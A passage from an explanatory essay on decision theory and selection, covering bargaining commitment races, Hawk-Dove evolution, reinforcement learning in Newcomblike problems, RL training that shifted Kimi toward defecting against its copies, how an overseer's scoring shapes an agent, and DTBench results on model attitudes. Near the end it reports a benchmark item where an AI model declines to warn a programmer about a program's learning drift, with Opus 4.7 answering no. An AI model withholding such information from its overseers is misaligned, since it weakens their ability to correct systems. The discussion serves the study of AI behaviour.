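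A more patient cooperator could avoid most of this loss. It could reinvest everything while it still had rivals and give its share later, losing little by the delay if the competition eventually ends. A single gift of 1% would also do little damage, since the giver would stay at 99% of its rival's wealth and not fall further behind. The large losses come from giving continually during the competition, and acausal reasoners are not the only agents that might do this. A CDT agent that sent 1% of its wealth each period to a distant charity would fall behind at the same rate.

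### Commitment races

Conditional commitments can secure cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. DiGiovanni is more worried about bargaining, where both sides prefer many possible deals to a fight but disagree about which one to accept. If one side commits to a demand and the other sees this before making its own commitment, the second side's best response is to take what is left. Each side therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. This is called a **commitment race**, and if both sides commit to incompatible demands, they fight.

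Updateless agents can still end up in conflict, even though they have no need to rush into commitments. When the time comes, such an agent can do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent foolish commitments, such as one made by an agent that had never heard of a good compromise. The conflict of interest remains, however. An updateless agent also disregards the other side's demand, because responding to demands invites large ones. When two such agents meet, they are in a game of Chicken in which both drivers choose at the same moment. Each will drive straight on if its initial beliefs make it likely that the other will swerve, and both can be wrong. A CDT agent that saw the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window would swerve, because it would know that the other car couldn't turn.

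DiGiovanni discusses a popular remedy he calls the Fair Policy, under which a player demands a fair share and rejects unfair demands with a probability that rises with their unfairness. Suppose two players are splitting $10 and one demands $8. If the other rejects this 40% of the time, the greedy player expects 0.6 × $8 = $4.80, which is less than the $5 it could have had by asking for half. But this deterrent also reduces the fair player's expected payoff to $1.20, from the $2 it would have got by always accepting.

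The deterrent works if the other side knows about it and responds sensibly. DiGiovanni questions whether we can count on that, because the fair player refuses to adjust its own policy to the other side's for fear of exploitation, and the other side may refuse for the same reason. If neither side adjusts, nearly everyone capable of high-stakes bargaining would have to arrive at the Fair Policy independently. Sharing a decision theory doesn't guarantee this, and agents may have to commit before they are very capable. DiGiovanni still expects hawkish demands to be the exception, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

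interstice objected that an agent could have other reasons to be moderate. It might read the other side's code and see that it would reject a high demand, or it might have learned from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair splits. DiGiovanni agreed that both were important possibilities. But an agent that commits to a high demand can hope that its opponent will read *its* code and back down. And if experience suggests that some agents have committed to high demands, then strict fairness towards everyone is dangerous.

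Yudkowsky has proposed a gentler procedure, which DiGiovanni quotes. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair. If they disagree, each offers a series of outcomes that get worse for both sides, but faster for the side making the offers. If the fair outcome is worth 100 to each side, the next offer might be worth 98 to the side making it and 99 to the other, and the one after that 96 and 98. The two series should meet somewhere. The result wastes a little value but is better than fighting, and neither side gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

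DiGiovanni likes these properties but thinks one side might refuse to take part. An agent confident that its opponent will back down has little reason to fear a fight. It may also suspect that its opponent will demand more once the procedure has made fighting unlikely. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved without the procedure, which is much harder to verify than an ordinary promise.

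### Hawks, doves and fair sharers

Selection need not settle such disputes by leaving only one way of bargaining, as the Hawk-Dove game, the biologists' version of Chicken, shows. Two animals contest a prize worth 4, which hawks will fight for and doves won't. Two doves share the prize and get 2 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes all 4. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10 through injury, so each averages 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.

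If a share *h* of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, the averages are:

Hawks: −3*h* + 4(1 − *h*) = 4 − 7*h*

Doves: 0 × *h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 − 2*h*

Hawks and doves do equally well when *h* is 0.4. Below that share hawks do better and multiply, and above it doves do, so the population settles at 40% hawks from any starting mix that contains both. Sixteen per cent of meetings are then fights between hawks, and everyone averages 1.2, although they would each get 2 if all were doves. Selection could also produce a single type that plays hawk at random 40% of the time, but this would cause just as many fights.

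We can now add a type that follows the Fair Policy. It shares with anyone who will share, and when it meets a hawk it fights 30% of the time and otherwise gives way. That is just enough to make demanding worse than sharing for the hawk, which averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−3) = 1.9 instead of the 2 it would get by sharing.

| Type | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a fair sharer |
|---|---|---|---|
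| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair sharer | −0.9 | 2 | 2 |

If everyone is a fair sharer, the policy is stable, because a lone hawk averages 1.9 while everyone else gets 2. But a few fair sharers who enter a population of 40% hawks and 60% doves average 0.4 × (−0.9) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.84, while the hawks and doves average 1.2, so the fair sharers die out. Their fights discourage hawks, but the doves get the benefit without fighting.

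A population of fair sharers is not entirely safe either. Without hawks, doves and fair sharers earn the same payoff, so doves can become more common by chance. Once doves exceed about 5% of the population, hawks can invade. If fair sharers always fought hawks, doves would have to exceed about 71% before hawks could invade. But such fair sharers would find it even harder to become established, because their average payoff among the original hawks and doves would be zero.

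Assortment favors sharing here, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a fifth of an animal's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random, the stable share of hawks falls from 40% to 15%. If that fraction exceeds two sevenths, the hawks disappear. Near-copies of one agent may therefore learn to share with each other quite easily, whatever decision theory they follow.

Bargaining between lineages is harder, because the best strategy depends on how the others play. In this game, a lineage that developed among doves would have learned to play hawk, and one that developed among hawks would have learned to give way. If those two meet, the first takes everything without a fight. But if both developed among doves, each expects the other to back down, so they fight and average −3.

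## What learning algorithms select for

Training an AI system is also a kind of selection, but it selects among one agent's behaviours rather than among rival agents. A learning algorithm tries different behaviours and makes the better-rewarded ones more frequent. In Newcomb's problem, the result can depend on whether the algorithm compares acts or whole policies.

Reinforcement learning methods, which train an agent through rewards, usually assume that the environment responds only to what the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that also respond to the agent's policy, including the probabilities with which it picks each act. In one example, a self-driving car randomly chooses each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful days bring fewer accidents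 and only slightly longer journeys, so the data favour careful driving. But once the roads are full of cars that always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys get much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily comparison could not reveal this, because the car followed the same random policy on both kinds of day.

### Comparing acts and comparing policies

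Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes and a predictor that reads the agent's policy. Let *x* be the probability that the agent takes one box. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability *x* and otherwise nothing. The average rewards are:

One-boxing: 10*x*

Two-boxing: 5 + 10*x*

The whole policy: *x* × 10*x* + (1 − *x*) × (5 + 10*x*) = 5 + 5*x*

| Chance of one-boxing (*x*) | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average from the policy |
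|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in every row, but policies that two-box more often earn less. If the agent shifts one percentage point of probability from one-boxing to two-boxing, it gains an average of 0.05 from the transparent box. But the opaque box is then full one percentage point less often, which reduces its average earnings by 0.1.

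Bell and colleagues studied "value-based" learners, which keep an estimate of how much reward each act brings. In a problem with a single choice, the learner updates its estimate after each try:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results displace old ones. One common type of learner, called softmax, chooses acts with high estimates more often than acts with low ones. The higher a setting called the temperature, τ, the more often it tries the acts with low estimates. If its estimates are accurate, the estimate for two-boxing is always 5 higher than the estimate for one-boxing, so it one-boxes with probability 1/(1 + e^(5/τ)). At a temperature of 5, it one-boxes 27% of the time and earns 6.3 on average. At a temperature of 1, it one-boxes 0.7% of the time and earns 5.03. Training usually lowers the temperature gradually, so this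 learner two-boxes more often and earns less as training continues.

Now suppose a developer runs many copies of the program, each with a different fixed value of *x*, and keeps the one with the highest total reward. The winner always takes one box and earns 10. Selection between competing lineages works the same way, since a lineage's growth depends on all the resources its policy brings in. Bell and colleagues note that earlier models of learning in Newcomblike problems, including Albert and Heiner's, usually have the learner assign values to policies directly. Such a learner converges on the policy with the highest expected reward. The same environment can therefore produce two-boxers or one-boxers, depending on what the algorithm compares.

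### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues call a policy **strongly ratifiable** if every act it might choose has the highest expected reward of any available act, given that the agent is following that policy. They prove that any policy a value-based learner settles on is strongly ratifiable, assuming that the learner's estimates become accurate once its policy settles and that it eventually chooses only acts with the highest estimates. If the learner settled on a policy that sometimes chose an act with a lower expected reward than another, its estimates would come to reflect the difference and it would stop choosing that act, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

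The only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes in this version of Newcomb's problem, and to always defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that uses the same policy but samples its actions independently.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one available. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will go to the city where he predicts the agent will be. If Death can read only the agent's policy, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a coin, which gives an even chance of survival. In other problems, several policies are ratifiable and a learner may settle on a poor one. Suppose an agent and an opponent with the same policy each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because an agent that chooses A against an opponent that always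 chooses B gets nothing.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle. An "ε-greedy" learner takes the act with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally experiments with the others. In Death in Damascus, it can never settle on tossing a coin, because it is always much more likely to choose one city than the other.

This restlessness can help in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an ε-greedy learner estimates each act's value by its average past reward, and after a long run of one-boxing it values one-boxing at about 10. Its rare experiments with two-boxing yield about 15, because the predictor sees a policy of nearly always one-boxing. Eventually the estimate for two-boxing passes 10 and the learner switches. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, so two-boxing yields only about 5. The estimate soon falls below 10, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. The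 estimate for two-boxing can hover around 10 only if the learner two-boxes by preference about as often as by experiment. So if experiments are rare, it one-boxes nearly all the time, although its policy never settles. Bell and colleagues' conditions on long-run frequencies do not rule this out. But the same learner would settle on two-boxing if it started with a low estimate for one-boxing, because the opaque box would then usually be empty when it experimented with one-boxing.

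A learner can also keep one-boxing because it stopped experimenting before it had tried two boxes often enough to discover that two-boxing would yield 15. For learners that may stop exploring, Bell and colleagues prove only a weaker condition, that all the acts a policy uses must do equally well. A policy that always one-boxes satisfies this automatically because it uses only one act.

The type of predictor also matters. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't defeat it by randomising. Bell and colleagues point out in a footnote that this is an ordinary learning problem, because each act has a fixed average reward. With the prizes above, one-boxing has the higher average if the predictor's accuracy is above 75%. At 90%, the average is 9 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, so a value-based learner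 that tries both acts will come to take one box. The learner only needs a record of the rewards from each act to do this, and doesn't need a view about acausal dependence.

Bell and colleagues think that a predictor that reads policies is more realistic for AI, since a program can choose pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities. That seems right for a predictor that has only the code. A predictor that also had the program's random seed could forecast individual acts, and the learner would face the ordinary problem again.

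An algorithm can also be designed to compare policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) presents an agent that considers a range of policies and picks the one with the highest guaranteed expected reward. "Infra-Bayesian" means the agent uses probabilities where it has grounds for them and otherwise prepares for the worst case. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. Against a predictor with 90% accuracy, always one-boxing averages $9 and always two-boxing averages $2. The agent one-boxed whenever accuracy was above 55%, which is when one-boxing earns more on average.

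This result is little evidence about what learning produces, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that picked the policy with the highest expected reward would have made the same choice. The agent's caution mattered more in another test, where the more rewarding of two options sometimes carried a risk of catastrophe. In worlds that were nearly all risky, it typically fell 9.6 points short of the best possible result, while an agent that wrongly assumed the worlds were mostly safe fell about 610 points short. In worlds that were nearly all safe, the cautious agent fell about 40 points short, while an ordinary agent with accurate beliefs fell 0.4 points short.

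### Training a language model against itself

Bell and colleagues did not study algorithms that adjust a policy directly without estimating the value of each act, which developers often use to train language models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 research note, reports an experiment that used such an algorithm to train Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model repeatedly played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, disguised as business decisions, for example, against another instance of itself with the same prompt. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2, so both got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected.

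For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the model cooperates 90% of the time. A cooperative answer scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, a defecting answer scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the group's average is 0.9. Training therefore makes defection more likely, even though a model that always cooperates scores 1 and one that always defects scores 0. The experimenters trained the model until its behaviour stopped changing, which took 70 steps.

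This has the same structure as the policy-reading version of Newcomb's problem. The other answers act as the predictor, since each cooperates with the same probability as the answer being scored. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, but the policy's average earnings fall as it defects more often.

Defection here isn't enough to conclude that training selected CDT over EDT, because EDT can recommend defecting too. According to the research note, EDT's advice depends on how well the model knows its own chance of cooperating. If it thinks that it either always or never cooperates, its choice reveals what its copy will do, so EDT recommends cooperating. If it knows its exact probability of cooperating, its choice reveals nothing more about the copy, so EDT recommends defecting. If it instead thinks every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, cooperating would raise its estimate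 of the copy's chance of cooperating to 2/3, and defecting would lower it to 1/3. Cooperating is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so EDT still recommends defecting. An EDT agent that had studied enough of its own past games would therefore defect, much as Eells's metatickle leads an EDT agent to take both boxes. An agent that could choose its probability of cooperating, rather than a single action, would set it to 1.

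A different setup could have strengthened cooperation instead. If both instances had used the same random draws, they would always have given the same answer, so cooperating would have scored 1 and defecting 0. If the experimenters had scored each answer by the two players' combined points, cooperating would have added 1 whatever the other player did. Either change would have trained the model to cooperate with its copies, without favouring any particular theory of why it should.

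According to the research note, companies are very unlikely to train their models on games this close to the textbook case. Similar pressure may exist wherever many instances of a model work together or compete, but it may be much weaker and noisier. Developers could also train a model towards whatever decision theory they prefer.

### What the overseer rewards

Sometimes nobody measures the outcome of an act directly, and an overseer, which could be a person or another program, scores the agent by estimating how good it was. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks which decision theory governs an agent that tries to maximise this score. Two theories are involved, the one the agent uses to choose acts and the one the overseer uses to evaluate them.

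In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor and the original prizes, the overseer may eventually see how much money the agent has made. If it does, it can score the agent by that amount without using a decision theory of its own. A CDT agent then takes both boxes, and an EDT agent takes one.

Now suppose the overseer sees only how many boxes the agent took. An overseer who uses EDT scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. Even a CDT agent will then take one box, since doing so causes a higher score. An overseer who uses CDT always scores two-boxing $1,000 higher, so even an EDT agent will take both boxes.

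| What the overseer sees | How the overseer scores acts | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | By EDT or CDT | Both boxes | One box |
| Only the choice | By EDT | One box | One box |
| Only the choice | By CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |

An overseer who believes in CDT and sees the agent take both boxes should agree that the opaque box was probably empty, because CDT agrees with EDT about what to believe after a choice, though not about how to choose. The most accurate estimate of the agent's winnings is therefore $101,000. But an overseer who always gives the most accurate estimate will teach the agent to take one box, so training a two-boxer requires scores that misstate how much the agent probably won.

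If companies competed by sending such agents to face Newcomb's predictor, companies whose overseers scored by EDT would earn about $900,000 per problem, while those whose overseers scored by CDT would earn about $101,000. The agents' own decision theory would not affect these earnings. Selection between the companies would therefore favour scoring by EDT, which a company could carry over to its next generation of agents even if those agents followed CDT.

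Oesterheld assumes that the agent already understands its situation and leaves the learning process aside. He suggests that designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail should have the overseer score the act before seeing any results. This makes the scores less accurate, so the agent may learn more slowly. Many real overseers will see both the act and some of its results, in which case designers would need to align both the overseer's theory and the agent's.

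### Do more capable models favour one-boxing?

The argument for acausal agents could still hold if competition favours general intelligence and intelligent reasoners come to endorse one-boxing. Researchers can examine the second premise using language models, which differ widely in ability and will answer questions about decision theory.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, now called DTBench, for this purpose. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the current version has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers. Kundu and colleagues reproduce one in which Alice, who is about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, wonders whether to wear a sleep mask. An EDT agent may do better if it can't see what is in the boxes. The other 130 questions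 are about attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself.

Capable models now understand the subject well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. The index leaves out the attitude questions, which have no agreed answers.

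Attitudes also vary with capability. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.7, describes a nearly linear trend in the company's results. The better a model did on the capability questions, the more often its answers about attitudes agreed with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes an evaluation of decision theory, so the company evidently considers the subject relevant to safety.

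A model can agree with EDT's answers without endorsing EDT. EDT and FDT nearly always recommend the same thing on these questions, and when asked directly, Opus 4.7 answers that it does not endorse EDT. The research note on Kimi reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in all 100 attempts. An informal poll, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that all the models tested take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion case. FDT recommends this combination, but so does EDT if the tickle defence works.

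The scores also measure some things besides decision theory. Emery Cooper, who checked the questions, reviewed those on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so the model disagreed with both. Only two were questions on which FDT clearly departs from EDT because it ignores what the agent has observed. Another 16 mix in other issues. In one of these, an AI assistant notices that a program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no, which counts as a CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT might well say the same.

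Still, the trend is evidence that more capable models are more inclined to one-box, whichever theory best describes their reasons. This could be because intelligent reasoners come to see the merits of one-boxing or, as the informal poll suggests, because models pick up the view from their training text. People who write about decision theory online, particularly on LessWrong, tend to favour one-boxing, and a more capable model may be better at absorbing their arguments. The models in these comparisons learned from much the same text, so they are not independent reasoners.

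The experiment with Kimi shows that capability and one-boxing don't always go together. After training, the model named CDT as the correct theory 3.4 times as often as before. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about a third of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. The trained model still answered nearly 90% of the capability questions correctly, so it could work out what each theory recommends in most cases.

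A model's stated view can also depend on the wording of the question. The experimenters mentioned a survey in which LessWrong users strongly favoured one-boxing, and asked Kimi whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT. It chose CDT 12% of the time before training and 25% afterwards. When they asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. When they asked instead whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that situation, it never answered yes, before or after training. It seemed to reason its way to agreeing with LessWrong that cooperation is rational.

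Stated views are therefore weak evidence of what selection favours. Training can change a model's opinions as a side effect, as it did with Kimi, but Kimi was rewarded for answers that defected, whatever it would have said about decision theory in general. If people choose models partly for how sensible their answers sound, competition could spread models that recommend one-boxing but have never faced a Newcomblike problem.

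A better test would have models of differing ability face predictors and copies of themselves for real rewards, with some models trained by comparing single acts and others by comparing whole policies. If the more capable models still took one box under both kinds of training, that would support the link between intelligence and one-boxing. If they did so only when the training compared whole policies, the training method would explain their behaviour better than their intelligence would.
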